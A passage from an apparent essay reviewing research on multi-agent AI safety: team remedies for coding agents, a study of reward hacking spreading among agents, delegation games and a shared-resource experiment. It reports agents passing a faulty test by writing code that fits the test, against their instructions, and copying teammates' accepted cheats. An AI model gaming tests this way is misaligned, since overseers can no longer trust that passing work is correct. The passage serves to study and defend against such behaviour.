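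The 84% figure does not prove causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. A coding agent that stays within its own module may be doing what its developers want, since rewriting other modules on its own initiative can also cause damage.

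The researchers then tried various changes to the team. The table gives the average improvement over the original team in percentage points, for sepsis cases caught and for articles in the recommended list that were not misinformation:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification for the whole system | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
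| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead could change any file to make the finished system safe. Using both the lead and the written specification was the most reliable remedy, although Opus 4.6 teams with both were still 8 points behind a single agent on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification made the coders more cautious within their own modules. It didn't make teams test more often.

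Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. It also did not reliably help to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw. Making one coder responsible worked better than making all eight responsible, which is hard to explain if the only problem was that each agent cared too little about safety. But the two instructions differed in other ways, so the number of responsible agents may not be the only reason.

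### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. His 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

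In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. He also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% of them cheated, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to teamwork itself. When he gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 (6%) did.

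Agents often copied teammates that cheated. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not always prevent copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents also copied cheats that were not presented as a teammate's work. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's.

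He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks that worked on a different problem, no agent copied the planted cheater.

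Other models were less easily influenced. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Here are the rates for three OpenAI models, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misconduct, which is true if the agent never sees anyone else's work. But he obtained these figures by showing agents a record he had prepared and counting how many cheated, which is much like measuring the response function of an agent deciding whether to share a post. One could probably use such measurements to forecast how cheating spreads, though he did not try.

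### Agents that serve different people

All of these teams shared a goal. When agents work for different people, the group can do badly even if every agent does exactly what its own user wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this situation, in which several people (*principals*) each have an agent choose for them.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each car 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose each car's preferences match its passenger's exactly:

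| | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers average 3. If the cars took different roads, the average would be 4. The passengers therefore do worse on average than they could, even though both cars are perfectly aligned with them and choose rationally.

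The loss can be much larger than in the pricing table, where two sellers that both price low lose 2 each, half the range between the worst payoff and the best. Suppose instead that both get 100 if they price high and 1 if they price low, while a seller that undercuts gets 101 and leaves its rival with 0. Pricing low is still dominant, but each seller now loses 99 out of a range of 101. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range, even when each agent is perfectly aligned and rational and there is only one Nash equilibrium.

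They therefore separate alignment from capability, both for individual agents and for the group, and show that a game can combine any levels of the four. Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose, given these measures. If each agent has exactly its principal's payoffs and never makes a mistake, the limit is

$$\text{loss}\le(1-C)\,(w_\star-w_0)$$

where $w_\star$ is the highest possible average payoff, $w_0$ is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $C$ measures the group's ability to cooperate, from 0 to 1. For the cars, $w_\star$ is 4 and $w_0$ is 3. If they can't cooperate at all, $C$ is 0 and the passengers may lose 1. If the cars agree to take turns on the motorway, $C$ is 1 and the passengers lose nothing.

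In this special case the formula adds little, because the definition of $C$ already depends on the average payoff the agents achieve. It shows that good outcomes need cooperation as well as alignment, but it doesn't explain what makes agents cooperate. Expected utility alone explains the bad outcome, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. But estimating the measures requires observing agents both alone and together.

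*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a conflict over a shared resource. Four copies of one model each managed a different user's electricity supply, with instructions to maintain that user's service for the whole run. They could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and began half full. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see how much the others took.

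The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The researchers varied the refill rate in 24-round runs with models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. The four agents together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. When it could refill by at least that much, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh, it ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. To keep it half full, the agents would have had to save about 1.8 kWh a night in total, less than 5% of their users' night-time demand.

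Self-interest alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested users would preserve the same reserve if they had a discount factor of 0.95, but that less patient users, at 0.90, would drain it about as badly as the worst of the three models did. The language models therefore behaved as if impatient, though the cause could be poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the shortage with Gemini, but not with GPT or Grok. The researchers didn't test one agent in charge of the whole reserve, so the experiment can't show whether having four agents caused the problem.

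### Does alignment compose?

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a group is not automatically aligned just because all its agents are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the claim without the qualification "by default" and argues that developers would have to establish alignment again for groups of agents, and again for the societies those groups work in. On this view, groups need their own tests and theory.

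The other reading is that each agent was responding to a prompt that nobody had tested. A model may be careful when it is responsible for a whole product and careless when it has one module out of eight, and both are facts about that model. On this reading, the agents in these studies already had bad habits that the usual tests missed, rather than being made worse by working in a group. Christiano suspected much the same of the companies in Critch's stories.

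The claim that alignment doesn't compose seems right, but it does not follow that groups need a separate theory. A machine made of light parts can be heavy, yet its weight is still the sum of the weights of its parts. Similarly, a team can write harmful proposals at a far higher rate than any of its members, and that rate can still follow from the members' rates and the rule for handling objections. The delegation game is a stronger case for a separate theory because its agents have no hidden faults, but it requires ordinary game theory, not a theory of the group as an agent.

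An experiment could help separate the two readings, but only if the single-agent tests were limited. If researchers could give a lone agent every prompt that arises in a team, and do so often enough, their forecast of the team's behaviour would have to be right, because the same prompt produces the same chance of each answer. They should therefore fix a modest set of tests before running any team. In one test, they might give a lone agent a coder's subtask, tell it that eight colleagues are doing the rest, and leave evidence in the shared folder that the finished system misses sepsis cases. In others, they might show it a colleague's objection or a cheat that has been accepted.

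The researchers would combine the measured responses with the rules about who sees what to forecast how new teams will behave. A competing forecast, estimated from teams running on other models, would use only facts about the group, such as whether one member is responsible for the whole system. If the single-agent tests predicted new teams well, facts about individuals that the usual tests had missed would explain the failures. If they predicted poorly and the group-level forecast was accurate across models, that would be good evidence for the collective view.

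Vaid's results favour the first outcome, since a prepared file was enough to make lone agents cheat. The large differences between models also count against a general law of teams. But nobody yet has a reliable list of the prompts a team will generate, so developers still need to test whole teams before using them.

The remedies that worked make it less clear whether to intervene on individual agents or on the group. Most of them changed what agents read, without retraining any model, but it mattered who read it and where. One warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 agents to 12, whereas a note from an honest agent in the shared record made almost no difference. Warnings also worked much better before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.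 Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Changing the model could also work, since replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on two of the three kinds of task without any change to the team.
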